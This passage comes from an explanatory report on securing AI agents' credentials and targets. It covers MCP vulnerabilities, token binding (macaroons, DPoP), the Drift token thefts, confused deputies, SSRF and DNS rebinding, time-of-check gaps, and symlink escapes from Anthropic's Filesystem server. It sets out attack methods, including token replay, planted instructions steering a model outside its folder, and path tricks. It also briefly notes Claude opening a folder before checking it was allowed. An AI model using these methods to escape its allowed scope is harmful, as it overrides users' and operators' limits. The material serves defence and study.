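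These rules also don't prove that a person answered the question. The client supplies the answer, so a malicious client can send "yes" without showing the user anything. The bank needs separate evidence that a person answered, such as a passkey signature from the user's phone.

### Responses sent to the wrong client

These checks all apply to incoming requests, but a server can also send the result to the wrong place. MCP's official TypeScript SDK had such a flaw, CVE-2026-25536, in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) rates its severity 7.1 out of 10.

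Each client numbers its requests from zero, so two clients often use the same numbers. The server kept a table that matched each request number to a connection. If a developer used one transport object (the component that handles connections) for every client, and two clients both sent a request numbered 3 at about the same time, the second entry replaced the first. The first client's result then went to the second client. This could happen even when the server had correctly checked both clients' permissions, according to the original advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536*.

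An agent may act on a result that belongs to someone else. If it asks the bank whether a $500 transfer went through and receives another customer's "no payment found", it may well pay again.

GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes a second fault, which occurred when a developer connected one server object to several clients. Requests the server sent during a tool call could go to the wrong client if the request numbers matched. For example, a request to confirm one customer's payment could reach another customer.

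Version 1.26.0 raises an error when a developer reuses these objects in this way. Developers are supposed to create new ones for each request, or for each session on servers that still have sessions. The mistake was most common on servers without sessions, which is how every server works under the 2026-07-28 version. The 2026-07-28 version also requires a request number to differ only from those of the same sender's other unanswered requests, so two clients can both send request 3. A server that handles several clients can't rely on the number alone to decide where to send a result.

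## Capabilities and tokens bound to a session or key

A state handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3` only identifies a basket, so the shop still has to check a permission list, which records the people and programs that may use each resource. A capability is a credential that names a resource and the operations its holder may perform on it. A bank that receives a capability can use it to decide whether to allow an operation, without looking up the caller.

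If the user adds an agent to the permission list for a bank account, the agent can pay anyone from that account, whatever task it is working on. With a capability, the user could let the agent pay one supplier for the next ten minutes, and the agent could pass this permission to a helper without anyone editing the bank's records. Permission is easier to withdraw with a list, because the bank can delete the entry, whereas it may not know who holds a copy of a capability.

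### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a capability that its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. Each restriction is called a caveat. Suppose the bank gives the user's host a macaroon for making payments, and the host wants the agent to pay only one supplier, only in the current session and only until 12:10, ten minutes from now. The codes form a chain:

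```
s0 = MAC(K, id)
s1 = MAC(s0, "payee = 44170093")
s2 = MAC(s1, "session = 7f3a")
s3 = MAC(s2, "time < 12:10")
```

Here K is a secret key that only the bank has, id is a random identifier, and MAC(k, m) is the authentication code of message m under key k. Each code is the key for the next one. The bank gives id and s0 to the host. The host computes the other codes, then gives id, the three caveats and s3 to the agent. When the agent requests a payment, the bank recomputes the chain from K to check s3 and tests every caveat against the request.

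The agent can add a caveat, such as "amount ≤ 500", by using s3 as the key for another code. To remove the time limit, it would need s2, which it can't work out from s3. Adding "time < 18:00" doesn't help either, because every caveat must hold. The host must keep s0 from the agent, since anyone with s0 can make a macaroon without these restrictions. López-Alt (2013) formally studied the security of several versions of macaroons in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*.

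The session caveat is harder to enforce than the other two. The bank can see the payee and the time, but it can't see which chat a request came from, and the agent could falsely claim to be in session 7f3a. To address this, the payment macaroon can require a second macaroon from another service. The host could run a service that checks that the session is still open and then issues the second macaroon, which is valid for one minute. The agent's software binds the second macaroon to the payment macaroon before sending both, so a fraudulent site that receives them can't use the second one with a different payment macaroon. Once the user closes the chat, the host stops issuing these macaroons for that session.

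None of these caveats limits the number of payments, so the bank still has to count uses. Only the bank can check the macaroon, because checking it requires K, and anyone with K could remove the caveats. A separate gateway would need a version based on public keys. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that the only real advantages of macaroons over older public-key credentials are speed and ease of adoption.

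Macaroons are also bearer tokens, so a thief who copies both the agent's macaroon and the session confirmation can use them until they expire.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers reused stolen bearer tokens on a large scale. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft that many businesses had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another without the user's password. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attackers had both OAuth access tokens, which authorize requests, and refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire.

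The attackers presented the tokens to Salesforce, which treated their requests as coming from Drift. They exported large amounts of data from 8 August to at least 18 August, and Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Because the tokens were valid, the attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce itself, as SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reported.

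The attackers searched the data for more credentials, such as keys for Amazon's cloud service. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own access tokens in the support tickets taken from its Salesforce account. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

If Salesforce had required proof of a secret key with every request, the tokens would have been useless to the attackers unless they could also use the key.

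### Three strengths of binding

| What the token is tied to | What the bank checks | What a thief needs besides the token |
|---|---|---|
| A session name | The request belongs to that session | A way to join the session or imitate it |
| A key | The sender can sign with that key | Use of the key |
| A key and the current encrypted connection | The sender has signed a value unique to this connection | Use of the key, or access to the existing connection |

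*HDP* includes a session name in its tokens, which is easy to do. A signature on the token stops a thief from changing the name, but the service receiving the request also needs a reliable way to learn which session the request belongs to. If the request only states its session in another field, the thief can copy the name from the token into that field. *aiAuthZ* has a stronger check because its gateway ties each session to a verified user. A session name alone still catches accidental misuse, such as a colleague's agent using the wrong token from a shared log.

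### Signing each request with DPoP

Proof of possession means that the sender demonstrates that it holds the secret key to which a token is tied. The IETF standard for doing this with OAuth comes from Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The agent creates a key pair and signs its request for a token. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, ties the new token to the agent's public key. From then on, the agent signs a new proof for every request, covering:

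- the request's method (such as POST, which sends data) and web address, without any search terms at the end;
- the time;
- a unique identifier, which can be 96 random bits;
- a hash of the access token;
- a recent nonce from the server, if the server has supplied one.

The bank checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token and that the other fields match the request. A thief with a copy of the token can't produce a new proof, and a copied proof fails at any other address.

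The bank can treat the identifier like an ordinary nonce and refuse any proof it has already accepted. The standard doesn't require this, partly because a large service may have many servers that don't share a list of used identifiers.

Unlike the nonces described so far, the server's nonce may appear in many of the agent's proofs. Its purpose is to stop anyone from preparing proofs far in advance. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a work computer, copies them to another machine and uses them later to avoid the bank's audit controls. Those proofs won't work if every proof has to include an unpredictable value that the server issued recently. A nonce can also contain the server's time, so the agent's clock no longer matters.

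DPoP does not protect the body of a request, which is where a payment's amount and account number usually are. Its designers deliberately left the body out because it is difficult to put a whole web request into a standard form for signing. They relied on TLS to detect changes in transit.

That leaves a gap if an attacker obtains a complete request, for example from a component that decrypts the traffic. In *DPoP & resource leaks*, a discussion among people working on a security profile for financial services, Joseph Heenan describes an attack much like the $500 transfer. The attacker takes the token and proof from a genuine payment request and sends them to the same address with a different amount and account in the body. Heenan did not know of a banking system where this would work, because most require the user's consent for each new payee as well as a signed request.

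Participants in that discussion concluded that a server nonce alone would not prevent the attack, but that refusing repeated identifiers would. That defense fails if the attacker blocks the original request, because the bank then receives the identifier for the first time with the altered payment. The standard lets developers add fields to the proof, so a bank could require the proof to include the action digest.

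Fett and colleagues recommend signing a fresh proof for every retry, so the bank still needs an idempotency key to avoid paying twice.

### Tying a proof to one encrypted connection

Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0*, propose a binding intended mainly for agents and other programs that call each other. It requires mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection identify themselves with certificates. It works as follows:

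1. The agent and the bank open a connection, and each computes the same 32-byte value from the secrets they have just agreed. Another connection would give a different value.
2. The agent signs a proof containing this value, a hash of the token and the time. It uses the private key that belongs to its certificate.
3. The bank checks the signature, the certificate and the token's hash, and compares the value in the proof with its own.
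4. The agent can send the same proof with later requests that use that token on that connection.

If a thief copies both the token and the proof and opens a new connection to the bank, the value in the proof won't match that connection, so the bank refuses the request. The agent also signs once per connection instead of once per request, as it would with DPoP. If a task passes through five agents and each sends 1,000 requests over one connection, this method needs five signatures and DPoP needs 5,000.

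Krishnan and colleagues' comparison of their method with DPoP isn't quite fair. They argue that theirs is stronger because someone who steals a DPoP token and its key can use them from anywhere, but a thief who steals the certificate's private key can also open a new connection and sign a new proof, which the draft lists as a remaining risk. The draft's better argument is that the certificate's key can be kept in a separate program that handles the agent's connections. A DPoP key often sits in the same program as the agent, so an attacker who tricks the agent into leaking its token may get the key too. Keeping the DPoP key in secure hardware would remove much of this difference.

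The draft also states that its basic proof doesn't prevent replay within one connection. A compromised component with access to the connection could resend the $500 transfer with the same token and proof, and both would pass. A legitimate retry would pass too. Developers can add a unique identifier, the method and the address to the proof, but the agent then has to sign every request, as with DPoP. The proof still doesn't cover the request body, so the compromised component could change the amount in a request it forwards.

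"TLS session" here means an encrypted connection, which may not correspond to a single user's chat. Krishnan and colleagues describe a service that sends requests for 100 users over one connection, each with a separate token and proof. The bank can tell which connection a token arrived on, but not whether the user approved the payment in the chat that is using the token. The token also isn't limited to one connection. If the connection drops, the agent opens another and signs a new proof for the same token.

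The method doesn't support decrypting traffic at a separate load balancer, as many companies do, because the service would have to trust the load balancer's report of the connection's value. Browser applications can't use the method either, because browsers don't give web pages access to the value. *OAuth 2.0 Token Binding* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2018), an earlier attempt to tie tokens to TLS, expired without becoming a standard. Krishnan and colleagues blame its failure partly on the need for a new TLS extension, which their own method doesn't need. They report one working implementation that rejected proofs copied to other connections, but its code isn't public.

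### What 80 failed attacks show

The hardware keystore from Sambrook and Sovio gives each conversation its own short session, using a protocol called SAGA. The agent uses a one-time key to agree on a secret with the keystore's side, and that secret encrypts a token. The token contains the agent's identity, its permissions, an expiry time, a limit on signatures and the user's exact request. In the experiments, each session lasted 300 seconds and allowed 15 signatures. The system stores the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, so planted instructions can't change it.

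Sambrook and Sovio tested this layer by attacking it directly, without a language model. They ran each of four attacks 20 times:

- sending an opening exchange again after its one-time key had been used;
- changing one byte of the encrypted token;
- replacing the user's request after the session had started;
- asking for more signatures than the token allowed.

All 80 attempts failed, but the result is closer to four successful tests than to 80, because the same code makes the same decision each time. The researchers also chose attacks they had designed the system to stop. An outsider might have started two sessions at once with one key, or restarted the server halfway through. None of the four attacks presented an intact token from one conversation in another, though preventing that is one of the layer's stated purposes.

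The session layer also can't detect whether an email has tricked the agent into requesting the wrong signature, so the system checks the document's hash separately.

### Reusing a signed prompt in a second session

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that signs the instructions agents act on. When an agent turns "pay this month's invoices" into "pay the supplier $500", the new prompt includes the original's signature and inherits its restrictions. As with macaroons, each step can add restrictions but can't remove any. The system also keeps a context for each session. This context belongs to one user or agent and contains the history and a counter that increases with every tool call.

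If someone replays a signed prompt from one session in another, three checks can reject it. Its counter may not match the second session's, its timestamp may be too old, and its signature covers the identifier of the first session's context. The identifier check matters most because the replayed prompt could pass the other two. Every counter starts at zero, so a request numbered 3 in the first session would match a second session that had also reached 3, and the timestamp might still be recent enough if the second session started only seconds later. The context identifier would still be wrong, and changing it would invalidate the signature.

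The counter is more useful for stopping a repeat within the same session, because it has already advanced when the copy arrives. But it would probably cause trouble for agents that make several calls at once, since the first call to finish would make the others' numbers out of date.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system detected every attack in six categories, including replay, with no false alarms. They don't give the number of attempts, and they leave the full evaluation details for a later version. Their table of guarantees also attributes the rejection of replays to a theorem that only limits how many times one prompt can lead to another. The context check is sound if developers implement it as described, but the reported 100% detection rate adds little evidence for it.

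### An attacker on the agent's own machine

Even when secure hardware stops an attacker from copying a key, malicious software on the agent's computer can still use the hardware to sign. Fett and colleagues warn that such an attacker can keep making valid DPoP proofs while the agent is online, and can send them to another device for use there. The attacker loses this access when the agent goes offline, unless they prepared proofs in advance.

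Keeping the key in a separate program helps against an attacker who can only read the agent's tokens, but much less against one who can control what the agent sends, because the program will sign the attacker's requests too. A payment still needs the user's signature from a separate device.

### Delegation

If an invoice agent asks a separate payments agent to send the $500, the payments agent can't use the invoice agent's token because it is tied to the invoice agent's key. Sharing the key would let the payments agent impersonate the invoice agent everywhere, and removing the binding would turn the token back into a bearer token.

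The usual solution is token exchange, in which the payments agent presents the first token to the authorization server and receives a new one tied to its own key. Krishnan and colleagues want to stop thieves from exchanging stolen tokens, but their draft isn't clear about how. In one passage, the authorization server requires a proof signed with the first token's key, which only the invoice agent has. In another, the payments agent checks the invoice agent's proof and then exchanges the token itself. The authorization server can't repeat that check because it wasn't part of the connection between the two agents. The draft suggests that the payments agent could send a signed statement that it checked the proof, but the server would then have to trust that statement.

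Macaroons make delegation easier because the invoice agent can add a caveat to its macaroon and pass it on without contacting the bank. If the caveat requires proof that the sender holds the payments agent's key, a thief can't use a stolen copy without that key.

### Slow revocation and long tasks

Birgisson and colleagues list four ways to revoke a credential. The issuer can make it expire within seconds or minutes, require recent proof that it is still valid, keep a central record of revoked credentials, or split it so that the holder has to collect fresh parts. All four involve a delay or extra messages. If the user cancels a payment just after the agent receives a ten-minute token, and the bank doesn't consult a central record, the agent can still make the payment until the token expires nearly ten minutes later.

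In the Drift case, revocation came too late to protect the data that attackers had already copied. The thefts began by 8 August, but Salesloft didn't tell customers until 20 August to reconnect Drift, which would invalidate the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that this first alert did not mention that the tokens had been stolen. On 28 August, an update to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, including those for services other than Salesforce.

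Short-lived tokens reduce this damage but cause problems for long tasks. A 300-second session would expire while an agent waited overnight for a manager. Krishnan and colleagues suggest certificates that last an hour or less, to limit the harm from a stolen key. But each of their tokens contains the fingerprint of one certificate, so an agent that renews its certificate also needs new tokens.

A refresh token lets the agent continue, but a thief who steals it can continue too. DPoP requires the authorization server to tie refresh tokens to a key when the application has no login credentials of its own, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. For an overnight payment, it is safer to store the approval in the gateway's ledger with its own expiry time and issue a short-lived token only when the agent is ready to pay. If the user cancels before then, the gateway can refuse to issue the token.

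## Checking that a request has reached the intended resource

Tying a token to the agent's key makes a stolen copy useless without that key, but the agent can still send its token to the wrong service, or send the right service the wrong account number. Target validation therefore has to check that the service is the one that should accept the token and that the account, file or recipient is the one the user approved.

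Suppose the user approves a $500 transfer to account 44170093, and the agent sends a valid token to the bank's payment server. The request has reached the intended server, but if it names account 44170039, with two digits swapped, the token is still valid. The bank therefore also has to compare the account in the request with the one in the approval, for example through an action digest.

### Naming the service in the token

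A token's audience is the service that should accept it, and many tokens state it in a field called `aud`. The authorization server can fill in this field correctly only if it knows where the client plans to use the token. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig (2020), in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, added a `resource` parameter to token requests for this purpose. For the transfer, it works like this:

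1. The client asks the authorization server for a token and names the bank's server, `https://mcp.bank.example`.
2. The user consents, and the authorization server issues a token with that address in `aud`.
3. The client sends the token with the transfer request.
4. The bank's server compares `aud` with its own address and refuses the request if they differ.

A token also has a scope, which lists what the client may do, such as "send payments". If a client asks for several scopes at several services, the token allows every scope at every service. A single token for reading invoices at an accounting company and sending payments at a bank would also allow payments through the accounting company, if it offers them. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name one service per token. The user can still consent to both services at once, and the client can then request a separate token for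 each.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to name the intended server both when they ask for the user's consent and when they request a token. That server must reject any token that wasn't issued specifically for it. These rules apply only to servers that use the protocol's authorization system, which is optional.

The authorization server may ignore the `resource` parameter and issue a token with a broad or wrong audience, and the client has no standard way to find out. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes returning the resource with the token so that the client can check it.

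### A token for one server presented to another

Suppose the user connects an agent to server A, which reads invoices, and to server B, which belongs to the bank. Both servers rely on the same authorization server. Server A's malicious operator copies the token from one of the agent's requests and presents it to server B with an order to pay $500.

If server B compares the token's audience with its own address, it finds server A's address and returns an error. If it checks only the signature and expiry time, it finds a genuine, current token for a real customer and makes the payment, provided the token's scope covers payments.

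Comparing a token's audience with the server's own address works only if the token was issued with the correct audience. GitHub's *GHSA-5H2M-4Q8J-PQPJ* (2026) describes a flaw in FastMCP, a popular framework for building MCP servers. Its login component ignored the `resource` parameter and put the legitimate server's address in every token as the audience. An attacker could set up a malicious server and list the legitimate server's authorization server as its own. When a user logged in to the malicious server, its operator received a token that the legitimate server accepted because the audience matched its address.

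The consent page showed the honest server's name, so an attentive user might have noticed something wrong. GitHub doesn't consider that a proper defence. This seems right, since most people would expect to see a familiar name there. Version 2.14.2 fixed the flaw.

Some servers skip the comparison. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14541* (2026), version 1.4.0 of Google's mcp-toolbox skipped it for one type of token if the operator hadn't configured an audience. It then accepted any valid Google access token, including one issued for an unrelated application. The software would have been safer if it had refused to start without the setting.

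An audience can also be too broad. The MCP Registry is a directory of MCP servers, and other organisations can run their own copies of it. Before version 1.7.6, every copy used the same audience, `mcp-registry`, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026). When a developer published a server to one registry, its operator could reuse the developer's token to publish at another. OSV rates the severity 2.1 out of 10, but the same mistake at a group of banks would be much more serious.

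A similar problem arises when one service hosts several tenants, customers whose data it must keep separate. If two companies use the bank's server at `https://mcp.bank.example`, a token for one has the same audience as a token for the other. Campbell and colleagues recommend including the tenant in the address, as in `https://mcp.bank.example/acme`, which helps only if the server compares the whole address. They also warn that when a token names several services, any of them can use it at the others.

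The token's audience usually identifies the bank rather than the account, because the standard recommends using a service's base address in most cases, so that one token works for all the service's functions. The bank could in principle give every account its own address and put that in the token instead.

Strict comparison can also block legitimate requests. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes audience mismatches among the faults developers reported, and in one project such a mismatch stopped the server from handling requests. A slash at the end of an address can cause a mismatch, so MCP recommends leaving it off. A developer who can't find the cause may be tempted to disable the check.

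### The confused deputy

Even when the audience is correct, a service can mistakenly use its own authority for someone who lacks it. This is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*.

Hardy worked on a shared computer system at a company called Tymshare. The system's compiler, which turned source code into programs the machine could run, had permission to write files in a directory called SYSX because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the company's billing records.

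Hardy explains why adding a check to the compiler doesn't work well. Refusing all files in SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever somebody added another. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and no way to specify which to use. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

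Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. The operators would give the compiler one for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the compiler could never use its own authority to write to that file by mistake.

The bank's MCP server can make the same mistake if it has one credential that can move money from any customer's account. Suppose an attacker logs in as a genuine customer and requests $500 from someone else's account. The token has the right audience, and if the server passes the account number on without checking it, the payment system pays because the request comes from a trusted server. To prevent this, the server has to check that the caller may use that account, or make the payment with a credential limited to that caller.

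### Proxies that skip consent

MCP proxies can be confused deputies too. A proxy is an MCP server that connects agents to a third-party service, such as GitHub. GitHub treats the proxy as a single application, however many MCP clients use it, so once a user has approved the proxy, GitHub may skip its consent page the next time.

An attacker can exploit this by registering a malicious client with the proxy and sending the user a login link. Because the user has already approved the proxy for a different client, GitHub doesn't ask for approval again, and the proxy gives the attacker's client access to the user's account.

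The Model Context Protocol therefore requires such proxies to ask the user for consent separately for each client before sending them to the outside service. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result.

A proxy that shows a consent page also needs to check which browser gave the consent. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) describes a second flaw in FastMCP, whose proxy didn't check that the browser returning from GitHub was the one where the user had consented. An attacker could consent in one browser and get the victim to finish the login in another. This resembles using an approval from one session in another, and the fix is similar. The proxy ties the consent to the browser and refuses a login that returns from a different one. FastMCP fixed the flaw in version 3.2.0.

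### Forwarding tokens unchanged

MCP forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to another service it needs to complete a request. Forwarding is the easiest method, but it works only if the server or the other service fails to check that the token was meant for it, or if the token's audience is too broad. Suppose the bank's MCP server forwards the agent's token to a separate payments service. If the token's audience is only the MCP server, the payments service should refuse it. If the audience is only the payments service, the MCP server should already have refused it.

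Model Context Protocol lists several consequences of forwarding tokens without proper checks. The payments service may assume that the MCP server has checked the token. A thief with a stolen token can use the MCP server to reach the payments service while hiding where the request came from. The service's logs may show the wrong sender, which makes the theft harder to investigate. The *Taxonomy of Runtime Faults* also includes this fault, so some developers do this despite the ban.

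According to the Model Context Protocol, the MCP server should instead get a separate token from the payments service's authorization server. Each token then has the correct audience. But the new token doesn't identify the account the user approved, so the MCP server must also send the payments service evidence of the approval.

### Checking who issued a login code

A client can also send secrets to the wrong place. In a typical OAuth login, the user approves access in a browser, and the authorization server sends back a short-lived code. The client then exchanges the code for a token. A client that uses one authorization server has only one place to send the code, but an agent's host may use a dozen servers, some of which it found only minutes earlier.

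In a mix-up attack, the operator of a malicious authorization server tricks a client into sending that server a code issued by an honest one. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* quotes MCP's designers as calling this attack "more prevalent" when one client uses many servers.

*OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett) defines a parameter, `iss`, to prevent a client from sending an authorization code to an attacker's server. The authorization server sends its own identifier in `iss` along with the code. Since the July 2026 version of the MCP specification, an MCP client has to record which issuer it expects before it opens the browser, and compare that with `iss` before it sends the code. If the client expects the attacker's server but `iss` contains a bank's identifier, the client doesn't send the code. The two values must match character for character,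 so even an extra slash is a mismatch.

MCP only recommends that authorization servers send `iss`, although its designers expect to make this compulsory. If `iss` is missing, the client rejects the response only if the expected server had advertised that it would send one. An attacker's server can choose not to advertise it, so if the bank's authorization server doesn't send `iss`, the client accepts the response and gives the attacker the code.

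The new version of Model Context Protocol (MCP) also restricts how clients use their credentials, which are the identifier and sometimes a secret that a client gets when it registers with an authorization server. Clients must store these credentials under that server's issuer identifier and never use them with another authorization server. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, the client has to register again. Without these rules, a malicious MCP server could name a new authorization server and collect the secret that the client received from the old one.

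### When the header and body name different tools

Since July 2026, clients that call a tool over the web have had to put the tool's name in a request header as well as in the body. Load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, can then read the name without opening the body, and gateways can use it to decide which calls need approval.

Suppose a request's header names `get_balance`, but its body names `transfer` with an amount of $500. A gateway that reads only the header treats the request as a harmless lookup and lets it through without asking the user. If the server reads only the body, it sends the $500 without approval, even though the gateway and server each handled the part they read correctly.

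Model Context Protocol requires any server that reads the body of a request to reject it if the headers and body don't match, or if a required header is missing. Servers on older versions of the protocol don't make this comparison. A gateway that bases its decisions on headers should check which version a request uses, and refuse requests that use older versions instead of trusting their headers.

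A server can also ask clients to copy certain arguments, such as a region or tenant ID, into headers. Even if the header and the body both name tenant 42, the caller might not be allowed to use that tenant's data. The model or an attacker may have chosen the number, so the server must check it against the caller's permissions. Account numbers are a poor choice for headers because systems between the client and the server can read and log them.

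### Surveys of deployed servers

There is some data on how many MCP servers require a login, but much less on how many compare audiences. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible servers. They sent each an MCP opening message and received valid replies from 7,973. They manually checked 100 of these, and only one was not an MCP server.

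Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% required no login, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. The risk is probably lower than the first figure suggests, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one of the sampled servers gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one. In 114 of them, anyone could register a client and have login codes sent to any address. Six accepted the same login code twice, although a code should work only once. The researchers chose servers where clients could register automatically and excluded many that they couldn't log in to, so the 119 weren't a random sample.

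The study tested for nine types of flaw, but not for a missing audience comparison. It found that 81 of the 119 servers (68%) also connect to another service on the user's behalf. Such a flaw would matter in these servers because any of them could forward a token unchanged.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched eleven sources in July 2026, including software directories and records of website certificates. He confirmed 640 servers and actively tested 414, of which 91.8% didn't use OAuth. The equivalent figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. The difference may partly come from the choice of servers, because servers that let anyone in are easier to test. Servers without OAuth may also use fixed keys, so the 91.8% may include servers with some other protection. These numbers will probably date quickly, because 41.6% of the servers Padilla confirmed in one round had disappeared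 three days later.

Neither survey shows how many servers compare audiences. The share is at most the roughly 30% of servers in the larger survey that use OAuth, and is probably lower, given how many other checks those servers got wrong. It is also hard to measure from outside, because a researcher would need a genuine token that the same authorization server had issued for a different service, and would have to present it to a server that should refuse it.

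Researchers can look for the confused deputy problem in source code instead. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a tool that follows each path from a tool call to a sensitive operation. The tool flags a path if the server stores permission from one caller and would use it for the next without checking who that is. Zhou and colleagues summarize the result as showing that servers commonly do this. On such a server, a colleague's agent could make a payment with the permission the user had given for the $500 transfer, even if every token involved had the right audience.

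## Targets that change between the check and the action

Comparing the account in a request with the one the user approved works well when the request contains an account number. But many requests identify the target indirectly, such as by a saved payee, a web address, a file path or a position on a screen. Another system later works out what this refers to, and by then the target may have changed.

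Suppose the user approves $500 for the saved payee "Acme Supplies", whose entry lists account 44170093. Before the agent pays, somebody edits the entry to list a thief's account. The payee in the request is still "Acme Supplies", so the request's digest matches the approved one, and the bank pays the thief.

The simplest fix, as with payees that have similar names, is to put the account number in the request before the user approves it. However, if a supplier really has changed banks, the user has to approve the transfer again before the money can go to the new account.

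### How slow reasoning widens the gap

The time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between checking something and acting on it. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file, then opens it by its path. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a path isn't a stable reference to a file, so an attacker can put a different file at the same path between the two steps.

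In an ordinary program, the check and the action may be microseconds apart. An agent has to wait for a language model to choose the next action, which usually takes seconds, and a person's approval can take hours. An outdated value can also affect more than one decision. According to *CoAgent* (2026), a value that an agent has read stays unchanged in its context, so the agent keeps reasoning from it after the real value has changed.

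Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this weakness in the AgentDojo tests, which cover banking, messaging, travel and office work. They removed prompt-injection tasks and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They marked a task as vulnerable if one call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. They found 56 such tasks, which are opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks.

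They tried three defences:

- *Rewriting the prompt.* A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- *Monitoring.* GPT-4o reads the tools' descriptions and labels risky pairs, and the software stops the agent before it completes one. This caught 25% of vulnerable tasks when the agent followed the benchmark's own plans, but only 14% when it made its own.
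- *Fusing tools.* The software combines two calls into one tool. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three measures in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The 12% is surprisingly low given that 56 tasks were vulnerable. It probably counts only the cases the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, which is 12% of 66.

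Fusing tools is the most useful of these defences, but the model can't read the first result before the second call runs. A fused tool works for "Pay the invoice if it is for $500 or less" because a program can apply the rule, but not for "Pay the invoice if it looks right", because the model would have to read the invoice first. There is little other research to compare these results with. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, lists only two papers in this category.

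### Web addresses that lead somewhere else

A computer finds a website by looking up the numeric address for its domain name. The domain's owner controls which address is returned and can change it at any time.

An agent inside a company's network can reach services that outsiders can't. In server-side request forgery, an attacker may give the agent a link to one of these services. A common target is 169.254.169.254, where machines rented from a cloud provider can collect their own credentials. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns that malicious servers can put such links among the addresses that a client fetches during login.

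One defence is to look up each domain and refuse to connect if its IP address is private, but attackers can bypass this check in two ways.

A redirect can send a client to an address it hasn't checked. For example, the client checks `https://invoices.example` and finds a public address, but the site replies with a redirect to 169.254.169.254, which the client follows automatically. To prevent this, the client should turn off automatic redirects and check each new address before following the redirect.

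In domain name system (DNS) rebinding, an attacker changes the address a domain name points to after the client has checked it. The client looks up the attacker's domain, gets a public address and approves it. When the client connects, its software looks up the domain again and gets 192.168.1.1, a machine on the company's network. The client should connect to the numeric address it has already checked, while still checking the site's certificate against the domain name. Checking the domain name again wouldn't help, because the name hasn't changed. The client shouldn't keep the address for long, because legitimate sites also change addresses.

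Operators can also send all outgoing requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. This protects every tool, including those whose developers forgot the checks, but only if agents cannot bypass the proxy. Operators also have to make exceptions for internal services that agents need. The Model Context Protocol documentation advises developers not to write their own address checks, because attackers can disguise a private address by writing it in an unusual number format.

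### File paths and links

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server lets an agent read and write files in folders that the user has allowed. Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes two ways to get outside those folders. The security company Cymulate reported both to Anthropic in March 2025.

The flaw CVE-2025-53110 came from comparing paths as plain text. If the user had allowed `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, the server accepted every path that began with those characters, including `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`, a separate folder next to the allowed one. Adding a slash to the end of the allowed path before the comparison would have prevented this.

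Anthropic released a fix in July 2025, but the same mistake appeared in its TypeScript SDK. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34451* (2026) describes a missing slash that let planted text direct a model to files outside its memory folder.

CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another path. When a program opens a link, the operating system opens whatever the link points to. The server followed each link to its real destination and raised an error if the destination was outside the allowed folders. But the code that handled the error treated it as meaning that the file didn't exist yet, so it checked only the folder containing the link. That folder passed the check, so the server proceeded.

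Beber used such a link to read `/etc/sudoers`, the file that lists who may act as an administrator. Beber also wrote through another link to make a Mac run a chosen program at the next login. Claude opened the folder before comparing it with the list of allowed folders and commenting that this might be a security vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 7.3 out of 10.

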